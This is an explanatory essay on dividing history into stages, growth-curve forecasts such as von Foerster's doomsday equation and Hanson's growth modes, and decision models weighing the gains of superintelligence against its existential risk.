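# Stages of history, the arrival of advanced AI, and how much risk to accept today

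## The argument from stages of history to accepting risk

Historians, economists and philosophers often divide the human past into a few long stages, for example foraging, farming and industry. A historical stage is a long period set apart by one chosen feature, such as how people get food, how fast output grows, or what kind of thing does the thinking. Some writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to dominate the next stage, and a few of them conclude from this long view that people today should be readier to accept danger on the way there. The economist Tyler Cowen drew this conclusion in a Marginal Revolution blog essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), which ends with the advice to "take the plunge".

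The danger comes mainly from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such systems might cure most diseases, but they might also escape human control. The worst result would be an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

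By December 2026 the question has become practical. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as Kai Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The volunteers behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. Also in November, the evaluation group METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence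 METR found most informative.

People close to the technology disagree about how much to slow its development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. His company's first step is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this step hopelessly small and wants a full stop.

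### The steps of the argument

In full, the argument for boldness has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Human history has stages.
2. A stage dominated by AI comes next.
3. That stage would be far better than the present.
4. Reaching it carries a risk of catastrophe.
5. The gain outweighs the risk.
6. So humanity should accept the risk now.

Someone can agree that history has stages and that AI will dominate the next one, and still reject the rest of the argument, because predicting that something will happen doesn't imply that it is good. For example, correctly predicting in 1910 that machines would soon dominate warfare was not a reason to welcome that change or speed it up.

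Doubts about the individual premises also compound. Suppose a reader gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Full certainty about the two historical premises raises it only to 51 percent. A low figure would mean that the long view of history gives the conclusion little support, though someone might still reach the conclusion by another argument, such as that a worse actor will build the technology anyway.

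### Whether an AI stage comes next

Archaeology, population estimates, and reconstructions of world product (the human economy's total yearly output) all bear on the claim that history has stages. These data do not settle the matter alone, because a scholar first has to choose which feature to sort by. Sorting by food source puts a boundary at the start of farming, while sorting by how people store information puts boundaries at writing and printing but not at farming. The early figures for world product are also weak, because economists estimate them mainly from population.

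Arguments that move from past stages of history to a coming AI stage often rely on growth rates. These can be expressed as doubling times, the number of years a quantity takes to double. An economy that grows 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30 percent a year, the threshold above which economists call growth explosive, it doubles in about 2.6 years.

Exponential growth has a constant rate, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose an economy with an output of 100 takes 20 years to double. If growth is exponential, every later doubling also takes 20 years. In the simplest form of hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate is proportional to output, the next doubling takes 10 years, the one after that 5, then 2.5, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 40 years. Output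 after t years is then 100 / (1 − t/40).

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 141 | 133 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 |
| 30 | 283 | 400 |
| 35 | 336 | 800 |
| 39 | 386 | 4,000 |
| 40 | 400 | no finite value |

For the first 20 years the two curves stay within about 6 percent of each other, which is far less than the likely error in estimates of ancient output. Anyone fitting a curve to the distant past can therefore have trouble telling them apart, although they lead to very different futures. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so a hyperbolic curve has to stop describing the world before its final date. A good fit gives some reason to think that growth has sped up as the economy got larger, but any date it implies for the next stage doesn't deserve much trust.

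Neither curve includes AI, so getting from "growth may speed up again" to "AI will dominate the next stage" requires a cause. The evidence for one comes from growth theory, which models how research, labour and capital produce more output, and what changes when machines can do the research. Someone could accept the historical acceleration but doubt this mechanism, and AI could transform the economy even if the curves through ancient data were worthless.

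### Better for whom

Growth curves cannot establish that an AI stage would be far better than the present. That judgment depends on forecasts of what the technology could do and on ethical views about whose lives count. An AI stage could be very rich and still bad for most people if a small group controlled the systems and kept the proceeds.

A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who might or might not come to exist, so the two views can lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts.

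Suppose humanity can launch superintelligence today with a 10 percent chance of extinction, or wait fifty years and launch with a 1 percent chance. Suppose too that a successful launch would end nearly all death from disease and ageing. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 3 billion would die during the wait, most of them people alive today. Launching now puts 8 billion lives at a 10 percent risk, an expected loss of 0.8 billion. From a person-affecting standpoint, launching now therefore looks better than waiting.

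Suppose that a surviving humanity would go on to include a further 1,000 billion people. Cutting the extinction risk by nine percentage points is then worth 90 billion lives in expectation, which outweighs the 3 billion deaths during the wait. These numbers are invented and the real ones are unknown, but the conclusion reverses whenever the possible future population is large enough and waiting reduces the risk.

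### How danger adds up

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for 40 years is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67 percent, so the chance of disaster is about 33 percent. The total is less than 40 percent because each year's hazard applies only if disaster has not already happened. Over a century the chance of disaster rises to about 63 percent, and any constant hazard above zero makes disaster nearly certain given enough time.

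If the hazard instead starts at 1 percent a year and halves every ten years, the chance of disaster over all future time is only about 13 percent. This explains the interest in the "time of perils", the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will become very low if humanity survives this period. If the hypothesis is true, a long future is possible and worth protecting, but if the hazard never falls, most of that future will not happen whatever people do about AI.

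Estimating the hazard from AI is harder than doing the arithmetic, because nobody has built superintelligence and there is no record of successes and failures from which to calculate a frequency. The evidence consists of tests on present systems, arguments about why control might fail, and the judgement of forecasters. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects the picture of AI as "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. If so, "the risk of reaching the next stage" has no single value, and a case for accepting the risk of a careful launch does not justify accepting the risk of a reckless one.

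### When a gain outweighs a risk

Decision models are the usual test of whether the gain outweighs the risk. The simplest uses expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the present is worth 100, catastrophe 0 and a successful AI stage 1,000. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1,000 = 800, and it remains worth more than the present until the risk reaches 90 percent. If success is worth 10,000, the break-even risk rises to 99 percent, so under this model a large enough gain justifies almost any risk.

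Most people do not value their own lives this way. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them, even with $10,000 added for heads. The flip leaves their expected remaining years unchanged, so the money should make it worth taking if every year counts equally. Someone with forty years left who refuses is treating the second forty as worth less than the first.

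Economists describe this with utility curvature, written as the Greek letter gamma (γ), which measures how fast the value of extra income or extra years falls as a person has more of them. In the standard formula, the utility of an amount x is x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), for any gamma other than 1. At a gamma of 0, ten times as much is ten times as good, and the break-even risk for a tenfold gain is 90 percent, as before. At 0.5, ten times as much is only about 3.2 times as good, and the break-even risk drops to 68 percent.

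When gamma is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling however much income grows. The modeller then also has to specify how good it is to be alive at all. With a gamma of 2, let utility be 5 − 1/x, where x is income as a multiple of today's and death counts as 0. Life today has a utility of 4, life at ten times the income 4.9, and life at infinite income 5. The break-even risk is now about 18 percent for a tenfold gain and 20 percent for infinite wealth.

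Reasonable people disagree about the value of gamma, and changing it can lower the acceptable risk of extinction from 90 percent to 18 percent. The economist Charles Jones's 2024 model, which weighs AI-driven growth against extinction, is highly sensitive to it. Anyone who claims that the gain outweighs the risk is assuming something about gamma, even if they don't mention it. Much also depends on what the gain consists of, because a person may tire of extra money long before tiring of extra years of healthy life.

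### From "worth the risk" to "now"

Even if the gain outweighs the risk, that shows only that launching is better than never launching. The conclusion is about launching now, so the argument must also compare launching now with launching later.

The kind of risk matters here. A state risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A transition risk comes from moving to a new technology, however long the move takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which calls the latter "step risk", gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. State risks are a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly. Transition risks don't generally favor either speed or delay, because delay helps only if the extra time makes the move safer. The two kinds can overlap. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition that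 left behind a lasting danger, and superintelligence could do the same.

Suppose the transition to superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk today, and the world faces a state risk of 0.5 percent a year from everything else. Launching now gives an 80 percent chance of survival. Waiting ten years adds a state risk of about 5 percent. If safety research lowers the transition risk to 5 percent in that time, the overall chance of survival rises to about 90 percent, and waiting is clearly better. If research lowers it only to 18 percent, the chance of survival is 78 percent, slightly worse than launching now. In both cases, launching now could be much better than never launching.

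The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient who accepts an operation risks their own life, but a company or government that launches superintelligence risks everyone's, and a favourable expected value does not by itself give it permission to do so. Bostrom, whose models often favour moving fast, writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations".

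## Dividing history into stages

Anyone who divides history into stages must decide which feature to sort by, where one stage ends and the next begins, what causes the change, and how the series continues beyond the present. The claim that an AI stage comes next is a decision about how the series continues, and it can be no better justified than the other three decisions, which it depends on.

### Stages by food

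The economist Adam Smith made the first three choices in the 1760s, in the *Lectures On Jurisprudence*. Smith wanted to explain why property law differs so much between societies, and sorted societies by how people get their food. This gave four ages: hunters, shepherds, agriculture and commerce. To show why one age leads to the next, Smith imagined ten or twelve people settling on an uninhabited island. They live by hunting until their numbers grow and game becomes too uncertain, and then they tame animals, which Smith thought took less skill than growing crops. When herds can no longer feed everyone, they turn to farming. Later they specialise in different crafts and trade what they don't need, first with neighbours and then with other nations, reaching the age of commerce, the last that Smith named.

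The scheme does help explain how societies treat theft. Hunters own almost nothing that anyone could steal, so theft hardly matters to them. Herders own a great deal, and Smith says those in Tartary punished theft with immediate death.

But some peoples of North America grew maize without ever having kept herds, so they had apparently skipped an age. Smith kept the order of the ages intact by narrowing what counted as farming. He said that the women only planted "a few stalks of Indian corn" behind their huts, as a seasoning, and that this was hardly agriculture. Yet later in the same lectures, he retells a story about a Canadian woman who goes to her field to reap her corn and hangs a string of valuables on a tree in her neighbour's field. People with neighbouring fields of corn are farmers by any ordinary standard.

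The French economist Turgot, in *Notes on Universal History*, had sketched a similar sequence around 1750 but gave a different cause. Turgot thought herding arose wherever people found animals they could tame, such as oxen and sheep in Europe or reindeer in the north. This fits North America better than Smith's account, because people there had few animals they could herd. Farming then fed more people than it employed, which freed the rest for towns, trade and the arts.

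Smith, Turgot and the Scottish economist James Steuart all used the sequence of hunting, herding, farming and commerce. But Menudo (2018), in *Turgot, Smith and Steuart on Stadial Histories*, finds that each explained change by a different principle and gave different conditions for the move from farming to commerce. Such disagreement about what drives change, even among people who agree on the sequence, is a problem for anyone who wants to forecast the next stage.

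Turgot also divided history by how people explain nature. At first they credited events to invisible beings like themselves. Philosophers then replaced the gods with abstract "essences" and "powers", which explained nothing. Much later, people formed hypotheses that they could develop with mathematics and test by experience. This division puts the latest boundary at the rise of modern science, not long before Turgot's own time. Dividing history by how people get food puts it thousands of years earlier.

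### Stages by class and investment

Karl Marx sorted societies by who owns the means of production, such as land and factories. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, explains that in Marx's theory, owners gain by giving workers as little as possible, until the workers revolt. Serfs overthrow feudal lords, which leads to capitalism, and workers later overthrow capitalists, which leads to socialism. Socialism then turns into communism without another revolution, because no opposed classes remain.

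Marx made riskier claims with this scheme than Smith did with his. He held that no society could skip a stage and that the socialist revolution would come first in the most advanced capitalist country, which was then England. It came first in Russia, which McDonough describes as feudal. Some Marxists credited Lenin's genius with speeding up history, although in Marx's theory impersonal economic forces, not talented individuals, drive history.

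In *The Stages of Economic Growth: A Non-Communist Manifesto*, the American economist Rostow (1960) sorted countries into five stages by their investment and leading industries. A traditional society first acquires the preconditions for growth, such as modern science and an effective national state. In the "take-off" that follows, investment rises from about 5 percent of national income to 10 percent or more. Around sixty years after take-off begins, the country reaches maturity, meaning it has the skills to produce anything it chooses. The last stage is high mass consumption, when most people have cars and household appliances.

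In a 1959 article of the same title, Rostow explained why growth should come in stages. New industries tend to grow quickly at first and then slow down, so an economy moves from one set of leading industries to another, for example from coal, iron and railways to chemicals and electrical equipment.

Rostow's stages apply to single countries, so there are several cases to check. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783 and Japan's to the last quarter of the nineteenth century, and listed seven other countries, including China and India in the 1950s. The cases are not independent, since Rostow also thought that Britain's take-off helped set off the others. Still, the sixty-year interval between take-off and maturity implies that China and India would mature in the 2010s. China arguably did, but not through steady growth from the 1950s. A catastrophic famine began there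 in 1959, and rapid growth came only after the reforms of 1978. India is harder to call mature by Rostow's definition.

Rostow wrote that "it is impossible to predict" what stage will follow mass consumption. Americans in the 1950s seemed to prefer larger families to still more goods, but Rostow thought it "a shade too soon" to announce a new stage "based on babies" from one case. The American birth rate had just peaked, and it fell by about half over the next two decades.

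### Stages that lead to AI

The inventor Ray Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into stages according to what processes information. You On AI's *Six Epochs of Evolution* lists them: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, a merger of biological and machine intelligence, and finally intelligence throughout the universe. Each medium processes information faster than the one before it, which Kurzweil says is why the epochs get shorter. But greater speed doesn't explain why the next stage should be a merger, since machines that think much faster than people might just as easily replace them.

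Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses a shorter list in *The Intelligence Age* (2024). In a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, he writes that technology took humanity from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age and then the Industrial Age, and that the Intelligence Age comes next. These names are based on different features. Stone is a material for tools, agriculture a source of food, industry a way of making goods, and intelligence an ability. Archaeologists who sort by tool material throughout place a Bronze Age and an Iron Age after the Stone Age.

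Altman attributes the new age to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* quotes his claim that deep learning "got predictably better with scale". He thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" or take longer. If "a few" means two to five, that period would end between early 2030 and mid-2038, counting from his September 2024 essay.

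The computer scientist Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he named "four great stages of the universe": dust and stars, planets, life, and designed things. Living things replicate, which for Sutton means that they make copies without really understanding what they copy. Parents, for example, have intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. Engineers who did know could change an intelligence however they liked, and the AIs they designed could design others.

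Today's AI systems don't fit this boundary well. A company can run thousands of copies of a large language model that its engineers only partly understand, because training produced most of what goes on inside it. By Sutton's definition, this is closer to replication than design.

| Author | Feature | Boundaries | Claimed cause of change | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Source of food | Herding, farming, commerce | Growing population, then specialisation | None named |
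| Turgot | Source of food | Herding, farming | Tameable animals, then surplus food | None named |
| Turgot | Explanations of nature | Abstract essences, tested hypotheses | Better observation and communication | None named |
| Marx | Ownership of the means of production | Revolutions against lords and capitalists | Class conflict | Socialism, then communism |
| Rostow | Investment and leading industries | Preconditions, take-off, maturity, mass consumption | New industries that grow fast, then slow | "Impossible to predict" |
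| Kurzweil | Medium that processes information | Life, brains, technology | Ever faster processing | Merger of human and machine intelligence |
| Altman | Several | Farming, industry | Technology, and now larger deep-learning systems | Intelligence Age |
| Sutton | How things come to exist | Planets, life | Each stage gives rise to the next | Designed things |

### How the feature changes the forecast

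Dividing cosmic history by physics produces different stages from Sutton's. The Christian Science Monitor's *The five ages of the universe* divides it by powers of ten in years and places the present in the second age, in which nuclear fusion in stars supplies most of the energy. This age ends as the galaxies run down, when the universe is about 100 trillion years old, some 7,000 times its present age. Sutton counts two completed transitions and a third under way now, whereas the physical scheme has one completed transition, and AI plays no part in the next.

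Both divisions accurately describe the same past. They differ because Sutton cares about how complex things arise, while a physicist may care about where energy comes from. An economist may care about neither and, like Robin Hanson, divide history by how fast world product doubles, which gives a series of "growth modes".

Even a single author can count the stages differently at different times. In a 2021 essay that the Marketing AI Institute quotes, Altman listed three past technological revolutions (agricultural, industrial and computational), with AI as the fourth. By 2024, his list no longer included computing.

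The choice of boundaries matters when someone looks for a pattern in the dates. If farming began in about 10,000 BC, industry in 1780 and AI in 2024, the gaps are roughly 11,800 and 244 years, so the first is 48 times as long as the second. If the next gap shrank by the same factor, the Intelligence Age would last five years. Giving computing its own boundary at 1945 makes the last two gaps 165 and 79 years, and the same method then gives the Intelligence Age 38 years.

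### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked forecasts of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" to mean the attempt to predict humanity's future from patterns or laws of historical development. The book contains two separate arguments against it.

A historical trend is not a law. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces Popper's example of a thread that can carry only one pound and breaks under two. A physicist needs a general law about such threads and some facts about this one to explain the break, and can test the law on other threads. Human history has happened only once, so nobody can test a law of its development on new cases. Popper compares the historicist to someone who carefully watches a single caterpillar and still can't foresee the butterfly.

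Trends can be real, but they last only as long as the conditions behind them. Popper's example is the trend Marx described towards accumulating means of production, which nobody should expect to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. Popper says the historicist's "central mistake" is to treat such a trend as if it needed no conditions.

Popper also argues that people can't predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and they can't know today what they will only discover tomorrow. McDonough illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from trends in population and resources but couldn't know what farmers and scientists would later learn. Marx may have helped defeat his own forecast, since capitalists could read his books and make concessions before the workers revolted. *Can we predict the future course of history?* adds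 Popper's claim that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. If that is right, a very capable AI forecaster would face the same limit.

Popper's argument is much stronger against forecasts of what people will learn than against forecasts of how fast they will learn it. Someone who could state a future theory in full would already have the theory. But people can often forecast that discoveries will come, or how often, without knowing what they will be. A drug company, for example, can expect roughly one in ten of the drugs it takes into human trials to win approval, even though it can't tell which ones will.

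Other critics doubted that anyone held the view Popper attacked. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, reviewing the book in *Historical Laws* (1959), asked "who has actually maintained what he is so efficiently destroying?" Mises Wire reports a related defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions. This defence may answer Popper's criticism of Marx, but anyone who makes it accepts Popper's main point, because a tendency can stop. Wal Suchting went further in *Marx, Popper, and 'historicism'* (1972), distinguishing two possible kinds of law of historical development and rejecting Popper's arguments against both.

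### Conditional forecasts

According to McDonough, Popper accepted that economists can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and the best reply to Popper starts from there. The philosopher Daniel Little develops a similar view in *Predictions* (2009). He defends forecasts of limited outcomes that rest on known causes and include a range and probabilities, but calls it "entirely indefensible" to forecast the total state of a society.

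Altman's essay contains a forecast of each kind. One, "If developers keep adding computing power and data, AI systems will keep getting better at hard problems", includes a cause and a condition, and people can check it year by year. The other, "The Intelligence Age comes next", is about a whole society. It also depends on what governments allow, who controls the systems and how everyone else reacts, and better deep learning doesn't determine any of these.

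Conditional forecasts also have a weakness. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, points out that a forecaster can never be certain of having found every condition that a trend depends on, and that the danger grows with the length of the forecast. If a trend needs five independent conditions, each with a 98 percent chance of lasting through any given year, the chance that all five last is about 90 percent over one year, 36 percent over ten years, and less than 1 percent over fifty. Siegler suggests two possible conditions for Altman's forecast by asking whether the algorithms will stop improving and whether the energy will run out.

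So the reply works well for forecasts of particular abilities over a few years, but poorly for a stage that is supposed to last for generations. Stating a mechanism also doesn't guarantee that a forecast is right, as Marx's case shows, but it lets other people find out sooner when the forecast is wrong.

A useful test is Popper's advice to try to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear. Altman partly passes, because he has warned that AI could become scarce without a huge expansion of computing power. Sutton calls the AI stage "inevitable" and argues separately that nobody can prevent it, but he gives no conditions for his four stages of the universe.

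### Common errors

People who already know which stages they want tend to draw the boundaries to fit. The usual sign is a definition that is changed to fit a difficult case, as Smith's was for maize. Rostow also exempted Canada and Argentina from his threshold for take-off, although a numerical threshold looks more objective. Investment in those countries had passed 5 percent before take-off because railways and similar works were so expensive. One safeguard is to write the definition down first and have somebody who doesn't know the expected answer apply it.

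Memory also distorts where people draw the boundaries between stages. OpenAI's *Introducing the Intelligence Age* describes a Super Bowl advertisement that showed sixteen steps from fire to ChatGPT. Ten of them, from the steam locomotive onwards, date from after 1800. Serious lists of milestones can be skewed in the same way. People know far more about recent inventions than ancient ones, so almost any list they draw up from memory will make history seem to accelerate.

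A more basic problem is that most schemes for humanity as a whole contain only two or three past transitions, which writers sometimes treat as a track record. Suppose all three transitions in a scheme turned out well. A process that turns out well only 37 percent of the time would still produce three good results in a row about one time in twenty. The record is also biased, because nobody would be around to count a transition that had killed everyone. Three successes are therefore very weak evidence that a fourth transition would be safe.

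Authors also like to put their own time at a turning point. In *Outlines of an historical view of the progress of the human mind*, the French philosopher Condorcet ended the ninth epoch of history with the founding of the French Republic in 1792 and assigned the tenth to future progress. He was writing under threat of execution by the republic's Jacobin leaders, and died in one of its prisons in 1794. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) opens with "We stand on the threshold of a new era", referring to an era of AI that learns mainly from its own experience. In the same year, Sutton put the present at a turning point in the history of the universe.

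A writer who claims to be living through a transition between stages could be right, since somebody has to live through each one, but the prior probability is low. If there have been three transitions since farming began and each took thirty years, they take up less than 1 percent of that period. The claim therefore needs strong evidence from outside the scheme of stages, such as AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, and not just a feeling that history is about to change.

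Finally, a later stage can be better for some people and worse for others, though many writers assume that later stages are better. Turgot described humanity as "ever marching onwards to its perfection", but in the same notes he wrote that hunters kept few or no slaves, herders began to keep them, and slavery became harsher among farmers as the masters' manners grew more refined.

Sutton makes the same assumption about AI. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he writes that if AI is the universe's inevitable next step, then people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He called the outcome an "unalloyed good" at a lecture in Singapore, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). But in the interview with Patel he accepted that the change could have good or bad outcomes, and said he was open to it partly because he thinks the world today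 is "pretty bad". Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change it would be.

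## Fitting a growth curve to the past and checking its forecasts

Schemes of stages are hard to test because an author can always redraw a boundary. Growth curves are easier to test because an equation fitted to estimates of past population or world product gives a figure for every later year, which anyone can compare with the real one. The best-known forecast of this kind was for 13 November 2026, when the fitted equation gave an infinite human population.

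### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the forecast in *Science* in 1960. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and threw out any that seemed only to repeat another.

They then needed an equation. Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans might be different, because people can communicate and cooperate, so they let the growth rate rise with the number of people:

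growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

Here N is the population, and a and k are constants to estimate from the data. If the exponent 1/k were zero, growth would be exponential. With any exponent above zero it is hyperbolic, and solving the equation gives a population that becomes infinite at a finite date, t₀:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

Fitting the curve means choosing t₀, K and k so that the formula comes as close as possible to the estimates, which was awkward to do by hand. The researcher David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suspects that the three authors first chose the date t₀ somewhat informally. The rest is then simple, because the logarithm of population falls on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the years remaining until that date.

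The best fit had K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The formula typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7 percent.

Because k is so close to 1, two population figures are enough to roughly reproduce the forecast. If k is exactly 1, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t₀. World population was about 1.65 billion in 1900 and 3 billion in 1960, so 1/N (with N in billions) fell from 0.606 to 0.333 in 60 years. At that pace it reaches zero 73 years later, in 2033.

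The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that November 13 was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact date was a joke (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The stated margin of error runs from May 2021 to May 2032.

### How the forecast turned out

In 1990, 36.87 years remained. Raising 36.87 to the power 0.99 gives about 35.6, and 179 billion divided by 35.6 is 5.0 billion. The real population was about 5.3 billion. For 2020 the same calculation gives 26.6 billion, more than three times the real figure.

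| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation stayed relatively accurate until about 1993. The table is consistent with this, but the match in the early 1990s is partly luck. Population had exceeded the formula's predictions for decades, and the predictions were about to exceed population.

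Someone checking the growth rate would have noticed the formula's error roughly fifteen years earlier than someone checking only population totals. Roodman notes in a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Under the formula, growth should keep rising. Actual growth had fallen below the formula's rate by the late 1970s, and in 1990 it was about 1.8 percent, compared with the formula's 2.7 percent.

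Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The predicted day passed without event. To mark it, Reich (2026) recalculated the formula against United Nations data in *Heute sollte die Welt untergehen* ("Today the world was supposed to end").

The authors probably expected this. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and calls it tongue-in-cheek. By Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted people to limit population growth before finite resources did. The original paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep the average family at slightly more than two children. Its forecast is also conditional, since the subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". Popper's objection does not rule out conditional forecasts,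 and in this case the condition was not met.

Part of the paper was serious, though. The authors concluded with "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, so their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

### Hanson's growth modes

One response to the failure is to replace the smooth curve with a series of growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time, as the economist Robin Hanson did in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In this model, growth speeds up only when a new mode takes over.

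Hanson started with a series of world product estimates by the economist Brad De Long, who had derived the early ones from population. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave 54 data points.

The simpler of Hanson's two equations adds up several exponential terms. Suppose farming has an output of 1,000 and doubles every 860 years, while industry has an output of 1 and doubles every 15 years. At first industry is a tiny share of the economy, and total output grows by less than 0.1 percent a year. After 150 years farming has reached about 1,130 and industry 1,024, and total output grows by more than 2 percent a year, although neither sector's growth rate has changed.

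With four such terms, Hanson got an average error of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbolic curve through the same data had an average error of 10 percent and went to infinity in 2004. But one of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, doesn't correspond to any obvious period of history. Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum can't describe a change as gradual as the industrial revolution.

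The other equation deals with this by combining an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which economists call a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) form. When a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the change from one mode to the next more abrupt, and an a near 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for industry, which helped farmers as well as replacing them. With this equation, three modes were enough, and the average error was 1.7 percent.

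| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Doubling time, CES |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

World product has never doubled in 6.3 years. In the CES version, industry is still taking over and catches up with the old economy only in 2020, so the 15-year doubling time that Hanson observed combines a very slow growth mode and a very fast one.

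To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. Farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times faster than the mode before. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by a hundred gives 0.15 years, or about eight weeks. Hanson preferred the CES version, which starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years and has jumps of roughly 140 to 250 times, so the next doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

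In the May 2000 revision of the paper, which Hanson began in 1998, the forecast doubling time is "measured in weeks". In the final version from later in 2000, Roodman reports, it is a matter of days. The change is smaller than it sounds, since 1.3 weeks is nine days. The choice of equation matters far more. With the plain sum, Hanson's method gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

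These forecasts rest on three past jumps in the CES version and four in the plain sum. Both counts include the change from growing animal brains to a growing human population, which compares the growth rates of two different things, brain size and world product. The date of the next jump is even less certain, ranging from 1963 to 2162 depending on the equation and on what Hanson held constant between modes.

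### Roodman's random hyperbola

Roodman went back to hyperbolic growth but added chance. Earlier curves treated plagues, wars and lucky inventions as errors around a fixed path. In reality a shock changes everything after it, since an economy that loses a third of its people also has fewer people to invent things. Roodman's equation for world product, Y, is in simplified form:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + a random shock

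The constant δ covers steady losses such as wear and forgotten knowledge, and s sets the overall pace. The exponent B determines how strongly the growth rate rises with output. Growth is exponential when B is 0, and the growth rate is proportional to output when B is 1, which is almost exactly what von Foerster found for population.

Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. This acceleration is slower than von Foerster's, but the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date.

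Roodman then ran the equation forward thousands of times with different random shocks. In one simulated history the economy takes off by 3000 BC, and in others it still has not by AD 5000. Actual world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories. Starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance of never reaching infinite output came out at about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible.

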